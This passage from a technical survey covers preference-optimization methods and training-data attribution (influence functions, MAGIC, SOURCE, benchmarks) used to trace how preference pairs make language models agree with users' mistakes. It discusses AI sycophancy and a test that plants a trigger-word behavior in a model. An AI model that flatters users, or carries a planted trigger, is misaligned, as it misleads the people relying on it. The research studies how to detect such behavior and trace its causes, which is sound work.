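The reversed ratings hurt the prediction-only method, as expected. They appear to have helped DR-CPO, which the theory does not predict and Lin and colleagues do not explain. The intervals reflect the number of test comparisons (600) but not the variation between training runs, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance in training. GPT-4's choices are also a noisy measure. Its agreement with human judges was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although the humans agreed with one another even less (0.17). Reversing every rating is also a simplified form of confounding, because it does not affect which texts people read.

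### Robustness to a wrong model of choice

Preference pairs record choices instead of ratings, so most training methods assume a formula that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a reply is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Under this model, a reward difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the reply with the higher reward.

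*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRPO, a method that doesn't require this formula to be correct. DRPO estimates how often people would prefer a new model's replies to those of the reference policy, the model that generated the replies in the dataset. It combines a model of people's preferences with an estimate of the reference policy, much as DR-CPO combines *ĝ* and *Pᴿ*. As in double machine learning, the bias depends on the product of the errors in these two parts, so only one of them has to be correct.

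In a test on movie reviews where they knew the true answer, Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers. With enough data, the estimates were still accurate if the reference policy was right, but the error stayed large when the reference policy was wrong too. In a summarization task with a flawed reference policy, GPT-4o preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. In a dialogue task, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model did only about as well as DPO.

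Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the idea of a reward but allows any increasing function Φ to connect it to choices:

$$P(\text{choose } y_1 \text{ over } y_0) = \Phi\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big).$$

This would include, for example, annotators who choose almost at random unless one reply is much better. Kallus develops three training methods. The first fits Φ along with the language model, and the second replaces Φ with a regression whose errors have only a second-order effect. The third avoids Φ by ranking whole pairs by how strongly they favor one reply. In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, DPO did well when choices followed the logistic formula and worse as they departed from it. The regression-based method did best throughout.

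| Method | Robust to | Still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward model (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar) | Correlation between prompts and labelers' aims | A record of the aims, and some mismatched pairs |
| DR-CPO (Lin and colleagues) | A wrong model of readers' responses | Known random assignment of texts, and overlap |
| DRPO (Xu and colleagues) | A wrong preference model or a wrong reference policy | The other one to be right, and overlap |
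| Semiparametric methods (Kallus) | An unknown formula connecting rewards to choices | One reward function, overlap, and a language model able to represent the best policy |

Neither DRPO nor Kallus's methods correct for the possibility that different people wrote and judged different prompts. They also don't remove a real preference for agreement, so if annotators favor replies that agree with mistakes, a more accurate method will learn that preference more accurately. Like Xia and colleagues' reweighting of PPO, all four methods train a model, and none estimates how a given set of preference pairs changed an existing one.

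### From the annotator's choice to the model's behavior

Suppose an experiment shows that annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time when the two replies are otherwise the same. To derive the 6 points in the running example from this figure, the developer also needs to know about the starting model, the optimizer and the other data.

Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized form of preference training, which maximizes reward while keeping the model close to where it started. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* measures how strongly training favors high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If every agreeing reply earns *d* more reward than every correcting reply, then

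$$\text{odds of agreement after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta d}.$$

In the running example, the model agreed with 15% of mistakes before preference training. After training, it agreed with 18% without the 600 pairs and 24% with them. Training therefore multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.24 without the pairs and 1.79 with them. The table applies the same rewards to other starting models and other values of *β*.

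| Agreement before training | *β* | After, without the pairs | After, with the pairs | Effect of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Original | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 points |
| 15% | Halved | 16.4% | 19.1% | 2.7 points |
| 15% | Original | 18.0% | 24.0% | 6.0 points |
| 15% | Doubled | 21.4% | 36.1% | 14.7 points |
| 40% | Original | 45.3% | 54.4% | 9.1 points |

The annotators and their labels are the same in every row, but the effect ranges from 1 point to almost 15. A model that almost never agrees with mistakes has few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

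Even the predicted direction of the change can be wrong. Suppose annotators choose an agreeing reply over a correction with probability 0.65, except for the 20% of agreeing replies that give dangerous advice, which they choose with probability 0.01. Overall, they choose the agreeing reply 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the dangerous replies have such low rewards that agreeing replies have a lower average reward than corrections. With *β* = 0.1, training lowers agreement from 15% to 14.7%. With *β* = 1, it raises agreement to 20.8%, because strong optimization shifts probability toward the highest-reward replies and almost eliminates the dangerous ones.

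Removing the 600 pairs might change nothing if the model can learn the same thing from the other 9,400. The opposite error is also possible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that when annotators reward agreement with valid claims, a model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. That study examined the labels in its three datasets but did not train models on them.

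Its experiment with automated judges does show how the effect of a fixed preference can grow during training. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with a judge that emphasized it and another with a judge that favored its opposite. On average, the first group agreed inappropriately more often than the second, by 0.34 points after 10 training steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The judges' instructions stayed the same, so a developer could not have predicted the size of the difference from the instructions alone.

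Reward models show more directly what training will encourage. Shapira and colleagues took prompts that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 replies agreeing with the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. These results support the predicted direction of change, but choosing among finished replies doesn't change a model's parameters, and the test doesn't show which preference pairs produced the rewards.

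Studies of preference labels are more useful for choosing which slices of the data to test. For instance, the 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena makes pairs about invalid moral and personal claims a better candidate than a random sample of its votes. To learn how much those pairs contribute to a particular model's flattery, the developer has to study that model or retrain it without them.

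## Influence functions: estimating the effect of an example without retraining

Influence functions use calculus to estimate how the final parameters would have changed if one training example had counted slightly less. This requires no further training runs, because every update during training followed a known formula. In the running example, influence functions give each of the 10,000 preference pairs its own score from a single trained model.

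### From a change in weight to a score

Let ℓᵢ(*θ*) be the loss on example *i*, the error that training tries to reduce, for a model with parameters *θ*. Training minimizes the average loss *J*(*θ*) over *N* examples. Now lower the weight of example *m* by a small amount *ε*:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta) - \varepsilon\, \ell_m(\theta).$$

Setting *ε* to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1/*N* removes the example. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇*J* = *ε*∇ℓₘ. Differentiating both sides at *ε* = 0 gives *H* · d*θ*/d*ε* = ∇ℓₘ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. If *f* is the behavior of interest, the estimated effect of removing the example is

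$$f(\text{without } m) - f(\text{with } m) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m.$$

The gradient ∇ℓₘ is the direction in which the loss on *m* rises fastest. Training on *m* pushes the parameters the opposite way, so removing *m* lets them move in this direction. The curvature *H* measures how quickly the average loss rises as the parameters move. The same push moves the parameters further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the data constrain them less there. The last factor, ∇*f*, converts the movement into a change in behavior.

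Suppose a model has one parameter, *θ*, and four training examples with target values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each is ½(*θ* − *y*)², so the best *θ* is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. The gradient on the last example is 4 − 10 = −6. Dividing it by the curvature and the number of examples gives the estimated shift in *θ* from removing that example, −6/(1 × 4) = −1.5. If agreement with users' mistakes rises by 3 percentage points per unit of *θ*, removal should lower it by 4.5 points. With a curvature of 4 and the same gradient, the estimated shift would be −0.375.

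Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, so the true shift is −2. The estimate is off because the formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight, and removing a quarter of the data is a large change. With 1,000 copies of each value, the estimate for removing a single 10 is almost exactly right. But the scores for all 1,000 copies of 10 still add up to −1.5, while removing them all shifts the mean by −2. Accurate scores for single examples can therefore add up to an inaccurate estimate for a slice. In this simple model, the true effect of removing 600 of 10,000 examples is 6.4% larger than the sum of their scores. The error can be much worse in a neural network, especially when examples are redundant.

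In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trace the method to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how to keep a few bad observations from ruining an estimate. For instance, the influence of a value on an average is the value minus the average, so one extreme observation can move the average by any amount. The efficient influence function used in double machine learning comes from the same idea.

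### A known procedure instead of an observed one

An influence function estimates the effect of a small change in one example's weight, starting from the actual dataset and using one known training procedure. This avoids confounding, the main difficulty with archives of old runs. In the invented archive, matching wrongly attributed 2 points to the 600 pairs. Those points came from an instruction to favor warmer replies elsewhere in the data. An influence function avoids this error because it holds the weights of those warmer replies fixed.

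Errors in the scores come mainly from approximation, but confounding can return when a developer interprets them. If the sycophantic pairs also have unusually long preferred replies, the developer can't tell from those pairs' high scores whether the agreement or the length is responsible.

### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along each of the approximation's main directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used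 this approach on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Researchers usually replace *H* with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature for the usual losses. They also usually add a constant *λ* to the curvature in every direction. This step, called damping, keeps nearly flat directions from producing enormous scores.

TracIn is a simpler, gradient-similarity method that leaves out the curvature. At several saved checkpoints, it takes the dot product of the gradient on a training example and the gradient on a set of test examples, then adds the results, weighted by the learning rate (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026, *Learning from the Right Rollouts*). An example gets a high score if a training step on it would also reduce the test loss. For pretraining data, where even storing the gradients is difficult, methods such as TrackStar approximate them more efficiently.

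Leaving out the curvature can change the ranking. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the behavior is equally sensitive to both. Pair P has a gradient of 10 in the steep direction, and Q has a gradient of 5 in the flat one. Gradient similarity scores P at 10 and Q at 5, but dividing by the curvature gives 0.1 and 5, so Q ranks higher. *Steering by Influence* (2026) argues that this correction favors examples that specifically affect the concept being studied over those that disturb the whole model.

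### What the scores approximate in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a language model. In their 2022 study, Bae and colleagues split the resulting disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, but the formula describes a small move from the final ones.
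- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the final parameters.
- Training usually stops before the minimum, so some of the change after retraining has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software solves the equation involving *H* only approximately.

They measured each part in models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. In the transformer, stopping early contributed most, which is worrying because developers routinely stop training language models before the loss reaches a minimum.

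The study concludes that the scores are good answers to a different question. They approximate what the authors call the proximal Bregman response function, the solution to

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \varepsilon\, \ell_m(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

Here *θˢ* is the finished model and *Dᵢ* measures how far the new model's prediction on example *i* has moved from the finished model's. The first term keeps predictions the same, the second makes the model fit example *m* less well, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were.

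To test this, Bae and colleagues removed one randomly chosen image at a time from a set of handwritten digits. The table shows how strongly the influence estimates correlated with the changes in test loss from each of three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training from the final model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
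| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the first two columns are very noisy, but the contrast with the last is clear. (Rank correlations in the last column were lower for some networks, with 0.52 for LeNet.)

In the running example, a score describes a small edit to the finished model that makes it fit one pair less well and changes almost nothing else. This may be enough to find mislabeled or unusual pairs, the use the researchers defend, but it's a weaker basis for predicting that flattery will fall from 24% to 18% after training on the other 9,400 pairs. The straight-line error also rose sharply when the researchers removed more examples at once.

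### Following the training path

Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption that training reached a minimum. It follows the effect of an example through every later update. If *r* is the sensitivity of the parameters to lowering the example's weight, *η* the learning rate and *B* the batch size, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \nabla \ell_m(\theta_t)\,\mathbf{1}[m \in \text{batch } t].$$

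The first term describes how later training preserves or erases the example's earlier effects, and the second adds a new effect each time the example appears. Suppose an example shifts a parameter by 0.5 and training continues for 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If the curvature is 2, each step keeps 80% of the shift, and about 0.006 remains at the end. If the curvature is 0.05, about 0.45 remains. An example's effect therefore depends on when it appeared, which the ordinary formula does not account for.

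Exact unrolling requires every intermediate version of the model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, report that the largest model anyone had used it on had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of *K* steps, it replaces the factor 1/*σ* that the ordinary formula applies to a direction with curvature *σ* by

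$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

With *η* = 0.1 and *K* = 100, this factor is still 0.1 when the curvature is 10. When the curvature is 0.001, it is about 10 instead of 1,000, because 100 steps are too few to move the parameters far along such a flat direction. The formula therefore acts as damping, but the training schedule determines its strength, so it needs no manual tuning.

In experiments on models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE used six checkpoints. It takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. It can also handle several training stages. To score an SFT example in a model that later went through DPO, it computes the example's effect at the end of SFT and then estimates how much of that effect survived DPO. Bae and colleagues describe the quantity they estimate as an average treatment effect, averaged over the random choice of batches.

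*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives a more exact answer to a narrower question, which is how one specific model would have changed if its training data had been different but its initial parameters and data order had stayed the same. With the randomness fixed, the data completely determine the result, so an attribution method could in principle predict it perfectly. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the result with respect to every example's weight by working backward through the whole training run. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, explains that MAGIC saves memory by storing only some checkpoints and repeating the steps between them when it needs an intermediate model.

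*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such derivative covers every subset of the training data, but that each new behavior needs its own derivative. This suits a developer who wants to explain a single measure of flattery. The measure must be differentiable, so the developer can't use a count of replies that agree with mistakes, but could use the average difference in log-probability between agreeing and correcting replies.

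Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth and must be modified first. Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction. That prediction was very accurate when they removed a random 1% of the data (a rank correlation of 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion parameters), but it may be less accurate for the 600 pairs, which are 6% of the data and all push the result in the same direction.

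### Effects of whole training stages

*Accountability Attribution* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to stages of training and describes it in terms of potential outcomes. The treatment is whether a set of updates happened. Without the treatment, training skips those updates and continues with the later ones.

Comparing the final models from these two worlds shows how much the final model's sycophancy would change if SFT had never happened but the DPO updates had still followed. The sycophancy study of OLMo 3 instead tested one model before and after each stage, so the 8.0-point gain during SFT is the change by the end of that stage. The two results would differ if DPO erased part of what SFT taught, or built on it.

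Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect by propagating the change from each skipped update to the end of training and adding up the results. The calculation accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters. They store the total as a vector, which they can multiply by the gradient of any behavior to estimate the stage's effect on that behavior. In image classification and toxicity detection, the method identified misleading correlations that models had learned across several stages. But skipping all of SFT is a very large intervention for a method based on small changes, so the method's estimates for language models would need checking by retraining.

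### One run or the average over runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a more favorable account of ordinary influence functions than the 2022 study. They prove that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, even when the loss has many minima, as long as training runs long enough with a suitably shrinking learning rate and settles into a local minimum. The two still differ only in directions where the loss is completely flat. In a regression task with a small network, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training.

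A developer can use this to predict the distribution of models that retraining would produce. They train several models with different seeds, compute the estimated shift for each, and treat the shifted models as approximate draws from that distribution. On this view, much of the poor agreement between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining is noise between runs.

Both explanations can be partly right. Noise would lower the correlations with retraining in the table above even if the scores predicted the average effect perfectly. But the convergence theorem describes very long training, and fine-tuning often stops after one or a few passes through the data. For such models, early stopping is still a reason to prefer SOURCE or MAGIC. For developers who care about the average effect over seeds, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs.

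### Scores for preference pairs

To score preference pairs, researchers replace ℓ with the loss from the relevant kind of training. For a reward model *r*, with preferred reply *y*⁺ and rejected reply *y*⁻, it is

$$\ell_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where *σ* is the logistic function. For DPO, it is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

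where *π_θ* is the model in training, *π*_ref is the model before DPO, and *β* is a constant.

Both gradients shrink as the model learns the pair. If a reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.5, the gradient is ten times as large as when the probability is 0.95, other things being equal. A pair the model has learned well can therefore get a low score at the end of training, even if it mattered a lot at the start.

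Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether the scores can find sycophantic labels in a dataset similar to the running example. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 4.17% of the labels, about 625 pairs, to favor the more sycophantic reply. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and scored every pair by its effect on the loss over 171 test pairs whose preferred replies were helpful and not sycophantic. To make the scoring practical, they used a fast approximation called DataInf and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

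A randomly chosen reversed pair scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other pair 71% of the time. In a similar test with labels that favored longer replies, the figure was 80%. Other statistical detectors reached about 60%. Sycophancy was harder to detect than length, probably because it depends on what the user believes. Since the other pairs outnumbered the reversed ones by 23 to 1, a list of the most suspicious pairs is still likely to include many pairs that were not reversed.

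The method also worked on real labels. Among the 100 original pairs that most increased the loss on concise replies, human reviewers judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Fifty test pairs were enough, but taking them from a different dataset lowered the detection figure to 62%. When Min and colleagues reversed the labels of harmful pairs and retrained, the reward model became more accurate on the test pairs. This supports using the scores to guide relabeling, but it doesn't show how much the original labels changed the behavior of a language model trained with that reward model.

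Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, studied language models rather than reward models. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, first with SFT and then with either DPO or PPO. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Recognition of immoral actions improved by 31%, and toxicity barely changed. SFT caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness, and the later stage caused most of the leaks. The paper suggests the models agreed with stereotypes because they had learned to agree with users in general.

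Li and colleagues scored the training examples with DataInf to trace these changes to the data, using separate losses for SFT and DPO. For PPO, they scored the effect on the reward model, because the language model learned from its own replies rather than directly from the pairs. They divided each score by the largest in its group and averaged the results, which gave contributions between −0.018 and 0.124 on a scale from −1 to 1.

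These contributions are weak evidence about causes. The test pairs contrasted the model's replies before and after the training stage, so a positive average mainly shows that the training data push the model in the direction it moved. Dividing by the largest score also lets one extreme example shrink all the other scores. The paper justifies the approximation by noting that the losses are convex, but the derivation needs them to be convex in the model's parameters, and they are convex only in its outputs. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples would be a more convincing test.

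### When the model generates its own data

In online reinforcement learning, an example also affects the data the model later generates and learns from. An ordinary influence function estimates only the example's direct effect on the parameters.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the target as the change in the final model when one use of one sample disappears and all later data collection responds. This is recollection, in Rege's terms. Their estimator tracks the sensitivity *Δ* from one update to the next:

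$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = A\,\Delta + B\,\Delta_0.$$

*A* carries the change through later updates, as in unrolled differentiation. *B* adds the effect of collecting different data, which depends on *Δ*₀, the sensitivity of the model that collected the current round's data. In a simulated moon-landing game, some samples that looked harmful within one round were helpful over several rounds.

The researchers checked the scores by removing groups of samples and retraining for two rounds, with new data in the second. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 in one simulated walking task and 0.22 in another, which are low in absolute terms but higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. Dropping *B* made almost no difference, though two rounds give feedback little time to build up. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays relatively small when the learning rate is low and falls from round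 to round. Rege's toy case, where replay and recollection have opposite signs, shows that this doesn't hold in every case.

The scores were still useful for filtering. Discarding the samples scored as most harmful and retraining reduced the amount of data needed to reach a given performance by an average of 43% across six control tasks, although two of the tasks took more computing time than ordinary training. Filtering also more than tripled the speed of training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic. Shu and colleagues likewise improved the reasoning of several language models by discarding replies with negative gradient-similarity scores. These improvements don't establish that the scores identify the cause of a particular behavior, because discarding noisy samples can help for other reasons.

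*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this directly by planting a behavior with a known cause. Its test suite, BehaviorTrace, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten SFT examples introduce the association, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning follow. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the replies can earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". The algorithm, GRPO, generates four replies to each prompt and rewards each relative to the others.

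In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the replies that had received the bonus lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds, while retraining without the same number of other replies had no effect. This confirmed that the replies with the bonus caused the behavior, so an attribution method should be able to find them. The table shows how well gradient similarity did in the main experiment, next to a control that ranks data by gradient size, regardless of the behavior.

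| Test | Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top-ranked replies that had received the bonus | Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| | Gradient similarity | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| | Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Picking the reply with the behavior from two replies to the same prompt (0.5 is chance) | Gradient similarity | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| | Gradient size only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

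Gradient similarity's result in the first test is much less impressive when compared with the control. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group whose replies all earn the same reward. The bonus creates differences in reward, so steps with bonuses tend to have large gradients, and the methods were identifying the steps in which the model had learned something. Among those steps, every method did about as well as chance, because Nautiyal had computed only one gradient per step, which all the replies in that step shared.

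The second test used a separate gradient for each reply and adjusted for fluency, because a model that has learned the behavior assigns low probability to replies without it. Which method did better varied from seed to seed. When the same seed-1 model generated a new set of replies, the result for gradient similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The planted behavior appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test replies for the three seeds.

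These results cover only gradient similarity and closely related methods in one small model. Nautiyal did not test RL-IF, SOURCE or MAGIC, and the reply-level test used newly generated replies because the logs did not include the original text. However, in all three seeds, the gradient from the planted word alone had a positive cosine similarity (0.11 to 0.30) with the gradient for producing that word in a real reply. Scoring short spans of text may therefore work better than scoring whole replies, but flattery is often spread across a reply and has no single word to score.

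## Benchmarks: how well attribution scores predict retraining

Nautiyal planted a behavior and so knew which replies had caused it. With ordinary training data, nobody knows the causes in advance, and the closest substitute is to retrain on different data and see what changes. Most benchmarks of attribution methods do this or try to approximate it with less compute.

### The linear datamodeling score

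Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), in *TRAK*, a paper that also introduced a fast attribution method. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each one, and records each model's output on a test example. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over many test examples. With *M* subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is

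$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. The invented example below uses only five, each trained on a random half of the 10,000 preference pairs.

| Subset | Sum of scores (points) | Predicted rank | Agreement after retraining | Actual rank | *d*² |
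|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 21% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | 2 | 22% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | 18% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 | 19% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | 5 | 15% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The scores rank the subsets well but badly underestimate the size of the effects. They predict a gap of 1.9 points between subsets A and E, and the actual gap is 6. The LDS depends only on order, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.8. Pearson correlation doesn't change under rescaling either. To check the size, the developer can regress the actual rates on the predictions. The slope here is 2.9, so the real effects are about three times as large as predicted. An LDS also provides no confidence interval for the effect of any slice. Error bars on a published LDS describe uncertainty about the correlation.

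Random halves are also a weak test of how well a method predicts the effect of removing a whole slice. Each half contains about 300 of the 600 sycophantic pairs, give or take 12. If every pair adds 0.01 points, the slice makes the halves differ by only about 0.12 points, while removing it completely makes a difference of 6 points. The test is even weaker when pairs are redundant. If 200 are enough to teach the behavior, practically every random half will teach it. A method that gave all 600 a score of zero could then have an excellent LDS and still wrongly predict that deleting the slice does nothing. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that adding up individual scores can discard joint effects, which a model that predicts the result for a whole subset can keep.

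### Four methods on one model

In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four of the methods from the previous section. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, scored the training data for its effect on 50 test items, and checked the predictions against 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
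| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

As expected, methods that follow the training path more closely did better. MAGIC did far better than all the others. Squaring the Pearson correlations suggests that MAGIC's predictions account for about 96% of the variation between retrained models, compared with about 9% for EK-FAC's.

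MAGIC predicts what happens when a model is retrained with the same initial weights and data order. In a similar experiment with GPT-2, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* varied the seed and found that the variance of the noise was 0.39 times the variance of the real differences between subsets. At that ratio, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 1/√1.39 = 0.85 with the results of single runs, so MAGIC's correlation of 0.98 almost certainly comes from retraining with the randomness held fixed. For a developer who wants the average effect over seeds, the correlation is likely to be lower.

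Scores from different evaluations aren't comparable. EK-FAC scored 0.464 in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation*, well above its result in the table. That evaluation averaged attribution scores over ten models and retraining results over five seeds, both of which raise the correlation. The number of subsets also matters, because the usual rank correlation is biased in small samples. In an image-classification test, correcting for this bias made an estimate from 32 subsets as accurate as an uncorrected estimate from 96.

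Retraining a large model hundreds of times for an evaluation is impractical, so the tail-patch score avoids retraining. The evaluator trains the finished model for a single step on the examples that a method ranks highest, then measures how much more probable the test output becomes. *LoRIF* reports that this score rises almost linearly with the LDS across attribution methods, except for one that compares internal representations. The test may favor gradient-similarity methods, though, because they also estimate the effect of a single training step.

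Retraining tests take less compute if they remove only the top-ranked data. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model. They used MAGIC to score individual tokens in 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data by their effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The top-ranked tokens clearly mattered, but a single removal doesn't test whether the rest of the scores are accurate.

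### Simple baselines

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attribution scores are useful in practice on three tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples in a dataset, and finding the training text behind a factual claim. It compares attribution methods with simpler alternatives, such as keyword search, similarity between a model's internal representations, and classifiers that judge text directly.

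The table gives the best result of each kind. The last three rows are for attribution in Llama 3.2 1B. AUPRC measures ranking quality and equals 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one.

| Task | Random choice | Best without attribution | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data, early stage (accuracy) | 46.7% | 47.7% (educational-value classifier) | 47.8% (MATES) |
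| Choosing pretraining data, later stage (accuracy) | 49.8% | 50.6% (educational-value classifier) | 50.3% (gradient similarity) |
| Choosing fine-tuning data for the MMLU test (accuracy) | 60.2% | 62.4% (weighted representation similarity) | 60.0% (LESS) |
| Finding unsafe examples among ordinary chats (AUPRC) | – | 0.83 (WildGuard classifier) | 0.70 (LESS) |
| Finding unsafe examples when the data include safe refusals (AUPRC) | – | 0.82 (WildGuard classifier) | 0.51 (gradient similarity) |
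| Finding the text behind a fact (share found in the top 50) | – | 0.55 (representation similarity) | 0.58 (gradient similarity) |

No method performed best throughout, and simpler methods often did better than the attribution methods. Many of the differences between data-selection methods are too small to be meaningful. Models fine-tuned on three random selections of data scored between 59.4% and 60.9% on MMLU, a wider range than the gap between the random average and the score for LESS, a gradient-based selection method. Gradient similarity also took 11 times as much computation as random selection.

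The drop from 0.70 to 0.51 is more informative. Jiao and colleagues added examples in which the model refuses a toxic request, and the attribution methods flagged many of them as unsafe. The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style but train the model to do the opposite. A developer tracing flattery to its source could have the same problem with pairs in which the preferred reply politely corrects the user.

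Attribution did best at tracing facts. In earlier benchmarks, the supporting text usually shared names with the question, which made keyword search hard to beat. Jiao and colleagues removed this overlap by replacing names in the training text, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a false fact. Keyword search then found only 24% of the supporting text in its top 50 results.

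### Training with and without a property

These tasks don't establish that the model learned a behavior from the examples that count as correct answers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked this by retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contain that property. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. An attribution method should rank the removed sentences highly for these questions.

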